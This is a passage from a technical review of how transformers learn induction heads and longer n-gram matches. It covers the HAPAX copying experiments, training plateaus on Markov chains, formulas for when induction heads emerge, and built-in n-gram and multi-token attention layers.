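Long matches also start helping later than short ones. At the beginning of a text there is nothing to match, and even when a passage recurs, a head that matches m tokens must see m tokens of it before it has a full match. If a three-token name recurs in a new setting, a one-token matcher can predict its second and third tokens, a two-token matcher only the third, and a three-token matcher neither. Soft matching reduces this delay because partial matches still receive some attention. A model can also use heads that match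 different lengths, like the long-prefix and short-prefix heads in GPT-2 small.

### In-context learning with less copying

Accurate copying accounts for only part of what a model can learn from its context. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a language model with much less incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the training error on a token whenever that token and the one before it repeat an earlier pair in the context. The model still reads the token as input.

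The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, one normally and one with HAPAX. They then gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and tested whether it could predict the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored repeats of similar tokens, reduced accuracy by 89%.

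Since HAPAX excludes almost a third of the tokens, its weaker copying could be due to less training. To check this, the researchers trained another model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it completed 93.5% of the random sequences, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The drop in copying therefore came from which tokens HAPAX excluded. HAPAX also produced fewer strong induction heads. At some point in training, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads gave more than 80% of their attention, on average, to the right successors in repeated random sequences, compared with one head in the HAPAX model.

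The researchers next tested 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the text, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. In some tasks, the right answer often appeared in the examples, so a model could copy it. When the examples did not contain the answer, the normal model averaged 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%. The HAPAX model was better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference.

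Much weaker copying thus left this kind of learning intact, and may even have helped it. The test is limited, however, because neither model did well on many of the tasks, the main comparison rests on one training run per method, and HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. HAPAX also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its average prediction error was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model.

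The HAPAX experiment cannot separate the effect of longer matches from that of one-token matches. Whenever a longer match correctly predicts a token, that token and the one before it also form a repeated pair, so HAPAX removes the training signal for both kinds of match.

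## How training extends the match from one token to several

In experiments on order-2 Markov chains, transformers first learned to match one token, then made almost no progress for a long time before learning to match two.

### Stages and plateaus

Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with three heads per layer on order-2 chains with 200 tokens of context. Throughout training, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the model's predictions with those of simpler strategies. The model passed through four stages, with long plateaus between sudden drops in loss, and finished close to the best possible predictor. The table shows what an ideal version of each strategy predicts after A B C D B E A B.

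| Stage | Strategy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform guess | 0.2 for each symbol |
| 2 | Token frequencies (unigrams) | B 0.375, A 0.25, the others 0.125 each |
| 3 | One-token match (bigrams) | C 0.5, E 0.5 |
| 4 | Two-token match (trigrams) | C 1 |

Learning a simpler strategy may delay the next one. Edelman's group tested this on order-1 chains with two symbols by changing the training data so that token frequencies were little or no help in predicting the next symbol. Models trained on the changed data learned one-token matching much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

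The group also calculated the first training steps of a simplified model with two sets of weights. One set determines which tokens the second layer treats as matching, and the other determines how far back the first layer attends. If all the weights start equal, the first step increases the weights for pairs of identical tokens about four times as much as those for other pairs. The first layer learns nothing useful in this step, because its largest increase goes to the current position. The previous position gets the largest weight only in the second step. The first layer therefore can't learn which position to attend to until the second layer has begun to compare tokens.

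Edelman and colleagues did not repeat the data experiment for two-token matching, where the result might differ. A model does not need a previous-token head to count token frequencies, so that stage could delay one-token matching without helping the model learn it. One-token matching does require such a head, which the two-token circuit can reuse.

### Why training stalls at shorter matches

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus through the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's average error. Training adjusts the weights according to this gradient, so progress slows wherever it is close to zero. The researchers prove that the gradient is close to zero at certain weight settings where the model matches fewer tokens than the chain requires, and they call these settings near-stationary points.

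The proof starts from a formula for the gradient with respect to any weight θ:

$$\partial_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \big(p_\theta(s) - p(s)\big)\,\partial_\theta \log p_\theta(s)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(s)$ is the model's probability that the next token is $s$, and $p(s)$ is the true probability. The average is over all chains and sequences. Each term multiplies the model's error by a sensitivity, which measures how much the prediction would change if the weight changed.

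Suppose A B and D B are equally common in a chain. C follows A B 80% of the time and D B 20% of the time, and otherwise E follows. A model that matches only B gives C a probability of 0.5 in both cases, which is 0.3 too low after A B and 0.3 too high after D B. If changing a weight affects both predictions equally, the errors cancel and the gradient for that weight is zero.

To improve, the model needs a weight that affects the two cases differently, so it has to use the token before B. In the setting Varre and colleagues analyze, the head that should fetch this token is switched off, and the matching head's query and key weights for it are also zero. Changing any one of these three sets of weights has no effect while the other two are zero, because the matching head can use the token only if the first layer supplies it and both the query and key weights for it are nonzero.

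For a model that matches m tokens in a text of length T, the size of the gradient is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_m - \hat{p}_m \rVert^2 + T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}.$$

The number c sets how sharply the heads attend. In the first term, $p_m$ is the true next-token distribution given the last m tokens, and $\hat{p}_m$ is the estimate from counts in the text. This term is small when the text contains enough matches for accurate counts. The second term comes from attention to the wrong positions, and it vanishes as c grows.

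Varre and colleagues state that the first term shrinks exponentially with the length of the text. That rate appears too fast, because the expected squared error of a frequency normally shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations. The conclusion still holds, because the whole expression goes to zero if c grows in proportion to T, as they assume. But the gradient may be far from zero in short texts. In their main experiment, with five symbols and 32 tokens, the last token has only about six earlier occurrences on average.

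That experiment used order-2 chains and a simplified two-layer transformer with two heads in the first layer. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. One head then shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again. The researchers saw the same pattern in a standard attention-only transformer. On order-3 chains, the loss levelled off near the values expected for matching zero, one, two and three tokens.

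At the one-token plateau, the second head therefore duplicated the first, whereas in the main proof it is switched off. The paper notes that the result also holds when several heads fetch the same token, as long as none fetches an older one. This version is closer to what happened in training.

The theorem doesn't explain how training reaches or leaves these points. Varre and colleagues suggest that the curvature of the loss or random variation between training batches eventually moves the model away, but don't analyze either.

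The theorem also doesn't explain why models learn to match the newest token first. On chains with independent, uniformly drawn transition probabilities, the older token is just as important. Under some further assumptions, the researchers extend their result to models that match only the older token, so training could in principle stall there instead. The order is easier to explain for ordinary text, because Goodman found that the newest token is by far the most important in English.

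Similar plateaus also occur in tasks that don't require counting in context. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers learn attention patterns in stages on higher-order chains whose rule is the same in every sequence.

### Learning which tokens to compare

During training, a model could learn directly which combination of tokens to compare, instead of only lengthening a match one token at a time. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a two-layer transformer that does this. The transformer has three trainable parts.

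- The first-layer heads copy preceding tokens from a fixed window. Their attention depends only on distance.
- A layer that takes the place of the MLP selects which of the copied tokens have to match.
- A second attention layer compares the selected tokens and averages the successors. A single number, a, determines how sharply it attends.

The selecting layer gives a weight to every set S of distances, up to a maximum size. Once each head copies one token, the score of a candidate position j is

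$$s_j = \sum_S p_S\,[\text{all tokens at the distances in } S \text{ agree}],$$

where the weights $p_S$ add up to one. With a window of three tokens and sets of up to two, there are seven possible sets, including the empty one. This differs from the matching heads described earlier, in which each agreeing token adds to the score separately. Here a pair can have a weight of its own, so the model can ignore positions where only one of the two tokens agrees.

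Chen and colleagues prove that training concentrates the weight on the one set that scores highest on a measure they call modified χ² mutual information. This measure multiplies how much a combination of tokens reveals about the next token by how often that combination occurs. Frequency matters because a match can affect the gradient only when it occurs, so rare matches contribute little to learning.

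If all runs of symbols are equally common, the measure simplifies to

$$\tilde{I}(S) = \frac{I(S)}{d^{\,|S|}},$$

where d is the number of symbols and |S| is the number of tokens compared. I(S) is zero if those tokens say nothing about the next one and d − 1 if they determine it completely. Adding a second token therefore pays off only if it increases I more than d times. With five symbols, I can be at most 4. If one token alone already has an I of 1, a pair would need more than 5, so training selects the single token even if the pair would allow perfect prediction.

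The selected set never has more tokens than the next token really depends on, but it can have fewer, and it can include irrelevant ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the set is certain to be right when only one earlier token matters, or when the number of relevant tokens is known and the choice is limited to sets of that size. Because the measure doesn't depend on the length of the text, a model that has learned too small a set will keep using it even in a long text with plenty of longer matches.

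### What the proof assumes

In the proof, the three parts are trained one after another. First, the weights of the wrong sets shrink exponentially relative to the weight of the right one. Then the heads for the selected distances concentrate their attention, which takes longer. Finally, $a$ grows quickly at first and then very slowly. The remaining difference from exact matching is at most of the order of $T^{-1/8}$, so halving this bound requires a text 256 times longer.

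The strongest assumption is that each head's starting weights already favour its own distance by a certain margin, with at least as many heads as tokens in the window. For three heads and a window of three, this margin means each head must start with at least 98.9% of its attention at its own distance. The theorem therefore assumes that most of the copying is already in place, and mainly explains the selection. Varre and colleagues point out that giving the heads different tokens from the start removes the plateaus they set out to explain.

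Every symbol must also have a minimum probability after every context, and the text must be long. The selecting layer is a mathematical substitute for an MLP, with simplified normalisation.

In the main simulation, the next symbol depended on the previous two, and each text had 100 tokens. The heads started with about 91% of their attention on the right distances, which is less than the theorem requires. The model still selected the right pair, and each relevant head copied one token of the pair. The researchers chose random chains that were almost deterministic, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, which makes a pair unusually informative and so favours selecting both tokens.

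Training all the parts at once was less orderly. The model first gave the most weight to the tokens two and three places back, a pair that includes one irrelevant token and leaves out the newest. The right pair later overtook it, and the loss dropped sharply. However, the right pair ended with only about 60% of the weight and two other sets had about 20% each, whereas the theory predicts that nearly all the weight goes to one set.

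### Why a single head can fail or succeed

Edelman's group trained single-head, attention-only models, which never learned to match more than one token. Rajaraman and colleagues trained models that also had MLPs and layer normalisation, and these learned even order-3 chains.

A simple obstacle to two-token matches is that a single first-layer head has to combine both preceding tokens in one sum. Suppose it gives the previous token a weight of $w_1$ and the one before that a weight of $w_2$. To check the older token of a two-token prefix, the matching head has to compare the sum at the current position i with the sum at a candidate position j, and that comparison includes several pairs of tokens. The proven limit on attention-only models doesn't explain the failure, because it doesn't rule out two-token matches.

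| Tokens compared | Weight | Useful for a two-token match? |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{i-1}$ and $x_{j-2}$ | $w_1 w_2$ | yes |
| $x_{i-1}$ and $x_{j-1}$ | $w_1^2$ | no |
| $x_{i-2}$ and $x_{j-2}$ | $w_2^2$ | no |
| $x_{i-2}$ and $x_{j-1}$ | $w_1 w_2$ | no |

The larger of $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ is never smaller than $w_1 w_2$, so at least one misaligned comparison always counts at least as much as the useful one. Separate lag heads avoid this problem because the matching head can compare some blocks and not others. An MLP and normalisation can also avoid it, as in the single-head construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can*.

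This makes the failure understandable but doesn't prove it was unavoidable. Rajaraman's group also trained for longer, and a model on a plateau can look as if it has finished learning. Training the same single-head model for the same length of time, with and without the extra components, would show which difference matters more.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Language models trained on ordinary text also acquire induction heads fairly suddenly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that predicts when. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and also examined training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Their estimate of the number of training updates before induction heads begin to form is

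$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Larger updates thus bring induction heads forward in terms of updates but delay them in terms of tokens.

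Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across 35 models. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts are numbers of updates multiplied by B and C. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates.

Whether induction heads form at all depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied two properties of repeated pairs. Frequency is the share of positions where a token A appears again after an earlier A B. Reliability is the probability that B follows again. The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics and fitted a boundary between success and failure:

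$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be at least about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9, about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the same number of pairs repeats in both cases.

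In a further experiment with artificial data, no induction heads formed by the main measure if the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, even when the researchers made 90% of the pairs repeat. High frequency and reliability always produced induction heads when the next token depended on the current one.

### What is known about longer matches

No comparable formula seems to exist for longer matches. Aoyama and colleagues varied only repeated pairs, and they measured induction with the standard attention test on a repeated random sequence, which doesn't distinguish match lengths. After the first token of the second copy, the last two tokens also match the first copy, so a head that requires a two-token match would score high too. The measured starting point could therefore be for heads that match one token or heads that require two.

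A similar boundary might exist for repeated runs of three or more tokens, but frequency and reliability would probably not be enough to predict it. Longer runs are rarer, and their continuations are usually more predictable. By the time a model starts to learn two-token matching, it may already predict many of these continuations from one token. The boundary should depend on how often the second token changes the prediction, which none of these experiments measured in ordinary text.

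There is also less theory about the steps after the first. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer an explanation of the sudden change from token frequencies to one-token matching in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. *What One Cannot, Two Can* leaves the full training dynamics on higher-order chains an open problem.

The closest evidence from language models concerns how much context a prediction needs. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that gives 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. On average, models learned tokens with longer dependency lengths later, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens. This fits the order seen on Markov chains, but a prediction can need a long context without needing a long match. If a name last appeared 300 tokens ago, a model may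 need all 300 tokens to predict the second half of the name, even though matching the name's first token would be enough.

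## N-gram heads built in by hand

Akyürek and colleagues found signs of two-token matching in transformers trained on formal languages. They then built the matching into network layers by hand, so that the networks did not have to learn it. These layers improved predictions on the formal languages and on ordinary text, and longer matches helped in both cases. Other researchers have since used the layers in reinforcement learning, loosened the matching rule, or changed attention so that a head can compare several tokens at once.

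### A layer with fixed attention

An ordinary attention head learns both where to attend and what to do with the information it finds. The n-gram layer attends by a fixed rule, and training adjusts only how it uses the result. At each position i, the layer finds the successors of all earlier matches on n tokens and averages their vectors with equal weights:

$$\text{output}_i = W_1 h_i + W_2\,\frac{\sum_{j<i} M_{ij}\,h_j}{\sum_{j<i} M_{ij}}$$

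Here $h$ is the output of the layer below, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ follows a match and 0 otherwise. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices.

The paper prints the condition for a match as

$$x_{i-k} = x_{j-k-1} \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n,$$

which leaves out the current token, $x_i$. Suppose the running example ended in D instead of B, giving A B C D B E A D. With n = 1, the printed rule would select the C at position 3, because A comes two places before it, even though C has never followed D.

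The Python code in the paper's appendix instead uses k = 0 to n−1, which includes the current token. On the original sequence, A B C D B E A B, the code selects C and E for n = 1 and only C for n = 2, as it should. The results presumably come from this code, so the formula is probably a misprint.

When there is no match, the code sets the average to zero and only $W_1 h_i$ remains, so the layer doesn't need a start token to attend to. The layer compares the input tokens directly, so it doesn't need previous-token heads either, and a single layer can match a prefix of any length.

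Exact long matches are often missing, so Akyürek's group inserts three consecutive layers that match one, two and three tokens. The rest of the network can learn how to combine them.

### Gains by match length

The researchers first added these layers to RetNet and GLA (gated linear attention), two architectures that compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. They trained the models on 2,500 inputs from RegBench, their set of random formal languages. The table gives the average distance between the models' predictions and the true probabilities, and how often the top prediction was a legal symbol.

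| Match lengths built in | RetNet: distance | RetNet: legal | GLA: distance | GLA: legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 80.0% | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 0.310 | 81.4% | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 92.5% | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 94.0% | 0.207 | 94.6% |

An ordinary transformer trained on the same data had a distance of 0.203, and its top prediction was legal 92.6% of the time. Two-token matching brought both of the other architectures close to that level. In RetNet, one-token matching hardly increased the share of legal predictions, but adding two-token matching raised it by 11 percentage points. Three-token matching added little, probably because two symbols usually identify the automaton's state in these languages.

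Each row also adds a layer, and the experiment has no control with two or three one-token layers, so the extra depth and parameters could account for some of the improvement. But the third layer reduced the distance by only 0.012 in RetNet and 0.004 in GLA, which suggests that an extra layer doesn't help much by itself.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text from SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books and code. They replaced the second layer and the second-to-last layer with three n-gram layers each. Each n-gram layer included a small MLP, and three n-gram layers together had as many parameters as one transformer layer. The table gives the models' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 16 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of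 16.

| Model | No n-gram layers | One-token layers only | Layers for 1, 2 and 3 tokens | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | – | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 | 2.6% |
| Transformer | 16.96 | – | 15.82 | 6.7% |

The GLA results are the most informative because both modified versions have six n-gram layers and differ only in match length. Matching one token lowered perplexity by 0.11, and matching all three lengths lowered it by 0.41, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from longer matches.

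The transformer improved most, but without a one-token control it is unclear how much of its 1.14 gain came from longer matches. Replacing two layers with six also made the network deeper, and the transformer may have had more room to improve because it started with the worst perplexity of the three models.

### In-context reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. In in-context reinforcement learning, a trained model reads a record of its own attempts at a new task and improves without any change to its weights. Algorithm Distillation, a method from 2022, trains a transformer to do this by having it predict the actions of other learning algorithms as they gradually get better.

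In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues added n-gram layers to this method, using a transformer with 20 million parameters. Each token in their models combines an action, the reward it earned and the observation that followed. The layers look for earlier points in the record with the same observation or the same complete step. Camera images are almost never identical, so a separate network first converts each one into 16 code numbers, and two images match only if all 16 are the same.

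In one task, the agent has to find a hidden key on a grid and then a hidden door. After training on 100 tasks, the n-gram model performed almost optimally on 100 new ones, while the unmodified method did much worse. Zisman and colleagues report that their model needed 27 times less data than the original method, using 7.5 million steps of experience compared with an estimated 204.8 million in the original study.

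That ratio compares the sizes of two datasets, and neither study found the smallest amount of data its method needs. The unmodified method failed on the small dataset but might have succeeded with far less than 204.8 million steps. Within the new study, the ratio is smaller, at four to one, because the n-gram model did about as well with 128 training goals as the unmodified method did with 512.

The n-gram layers also made good training settings easier to find. In a simpler task with one hidden goal, a random search found near-optimal settings after about 20 attempts with the layers and more than 400 without them.

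These benefits don't seem to depend on longer matches. In a three-dimensional version of the simpler task, models that could match up to one, two or three tokens scored 0.74, 0.71 and 0.76, with no significant difference between them. One token may be enough here because it describes a whole step.

Zisman's group also tested a layer with shuffled matches, so that it attended to the wrong places. Models with this layer scored 0.51, compared with 0.52 for models without an n-gram layer. They wanted to check that a faulty layer does no harm, but the result also shows that the gains came from correct matches, not from the additional parameters. A similar test on ordinary text would help explain the improvement in Akyürek and colleagues' transformer.

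### Fuzzy matches

Exact matching misses prefixes that have similar meanings but different words. If a text mentions "a large dog" and later has "a big", a fixed n-gram layer finds no match for "big", but a fuzzy match could find "large" and suggest "dog".

In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) present a model, first called Induction-Gram, that searches the context for both exact n-gram matches and similar sequences, using a neural network to measure similarity. It improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models. It also improved predictions of brain activity recorded by fMRI by 20%.

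This model is meant to make predictions that people can trace to particular places in the text, so Kim and colleagues compare it mainly with other interpretable models. Its gains are evidence that matching is a good basis for an interpretable model, but they don't show that a transformer would benefit from a built-in fuzzy matcher. Some transformer heads already match related words, as in the "aunt" and "uncle" examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

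### Comparing several queries and keys

Another approach is to make longer matches easier for attention to learn. Instead of relying on earlier layers to pack several tokens into one query and one key, Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, add up the scores of neighbouring queries and keys before the softmax. Apart from a scaling factor, the new score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \theta_{a,b}\; q_{i-a} \cdot k_{j-b}.$$

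Each head learns its own grid of weights θ, called a kernel. Suppose each query and key represents only the token at its own position, and all the weights are zero except $\theta_{0,1}$ and $\theta_{1,2}$. The score then becomes

$$s_{ij} = \theta_{0,1}\,[x_i = x_{j-1}] + \theta_{1,2}\,[x_{i-1} = x_{j-2}].$$

This is the score of the two-token matching head that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, with the kernel weights serving as match weights. The head needs no previous-token heads, and partial matches still add to the score. In the main experiments, the kernels covered six queries and eleven keys, enough for a single head to match five tokens.

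Training doesn't have to produce such a kernel, and many of the learned kernels stayed close to ordinary attention. But at least one had a diagonal pattern that increased attention when a run of queries matched a run of keys. In a test where the model had to retrieve a number associated with a city, the head with this kernel concentrated its attention on the sentence that contained the answer.

The researchers trained models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens. The new attention lowered perplexity from 11.25 to 11.09, or 1.4%. Most of this improvement depended on other parts of the full method, which also mixes the attention of different heads and normalises their outputs. Without the mixing between heads, combining neighbouring queries and keys did little for average prediction, with a perplexity of 11.23 for two of the kernel sizes tested and 11.31 for a larger one.

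Retrieval improved more. When a text contained six such city sentences, accuracy rose from 44.7% with an ordinary transformer to 63.0% with the full method, and to 77.4% when the researchers left out the normalisation. They didn't measure how much of the improvement came from matching runs of tokens. The method is less practical because it is incompatible with the optimised software that most models use to compute attention.

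*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler change that helps with one-token matches. Each position's key and value can include those of the preceding position, so a key can represent the preceding token without a separate previous-token head. Xu and colleagues report better performance or faster learning in models ranging from toy models to those with more than 10 billion parameters.

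### Does a gain mean that the model lacked such heads?

Akyürek's group conclude that current models are not good at learning n-gram heads from ordinary text, particularly at 340 million parameters. The GLA comparison supports the narrower claim that, after that amount of training, built-in longer matches still provided useful information that the model wasn't using as well on its own. Transformers could have learned n-gram heads and still have benefited from built-in ones, because a fixed layer is exact, works from the first training step and leaves other heads free for other tasks.

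The head start is probably a small part of the explanation for one-token matches. If the training sequences had 2,048 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads would begin to form after about 330 million tokens, less than 5% of the training run. Heads for longer matches could form much later, but no comparable formula predicts when.

A model that fails to learn something may still be capable of it, as an experiment by Golovneva and colleagues shows. Small transformers had to find the one block of five letters that contained two given letters. When they had to output the whole block, their average error rate was 51.6%, with a standard deviation of 43.1 points across three runs. When they had to output only its last letter, the error rate was 1.3%. The transformers could evidently find the right block, but training did not reliably teach them to do so in both versions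 of the task. Models with multi-token attention had error rates of 0.1% or less on both versions.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* describes an output head that learns which earlier token to copy, with no fixed match length. The head improved prediction at every model size tested, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with training on up to 200 billion tokens. Models with this head also relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the new head took over part of their function.

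However, these models also got better at predicting tokens that they did not copy. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the copying head's effect on training. An ordinary output layer compresses the error signal for the whole vocabulary into a much shorter vector, so a lot of information never reaches the rest of the network. The copying head provides another route for that information. This explanation doesn't apply directly to n-gram layers, which sit inside the network and don't bypass the output layer. But it shows that a gain from adding a copying mechanism need not mean the model was bad at copying.

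Encouraging induction through the training data has been less successful. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports experiments in which artificial copying examples replaced some of the natural text used to train models of 130 million to 1 billion parameters, with total computation held constant. Models trained only on natural text had better perplexity at every size, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

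No one seems to have tested fixed n-gram layers in a language model with more than 340 million parameters. Some larger models have similarly named components that do something else. *Lngram* (2026), for example, uses recent tokens to look up patterns stored during training, instead of searching the current text for earlier matches.

Large models may also have less to gain from the fixed layers, since many heads in Mistral-7B already favour longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* tested how well copying from an earlier occurrence of the current token predicts that model's top-ranked next token. Rules that selected the occurrence from the text alone gave only a little over half the improvement gained by using the occurrences that the model's own heads selected. An exact-match layer could use only such rules, but it could still help by handling the simple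 cases with less compute.
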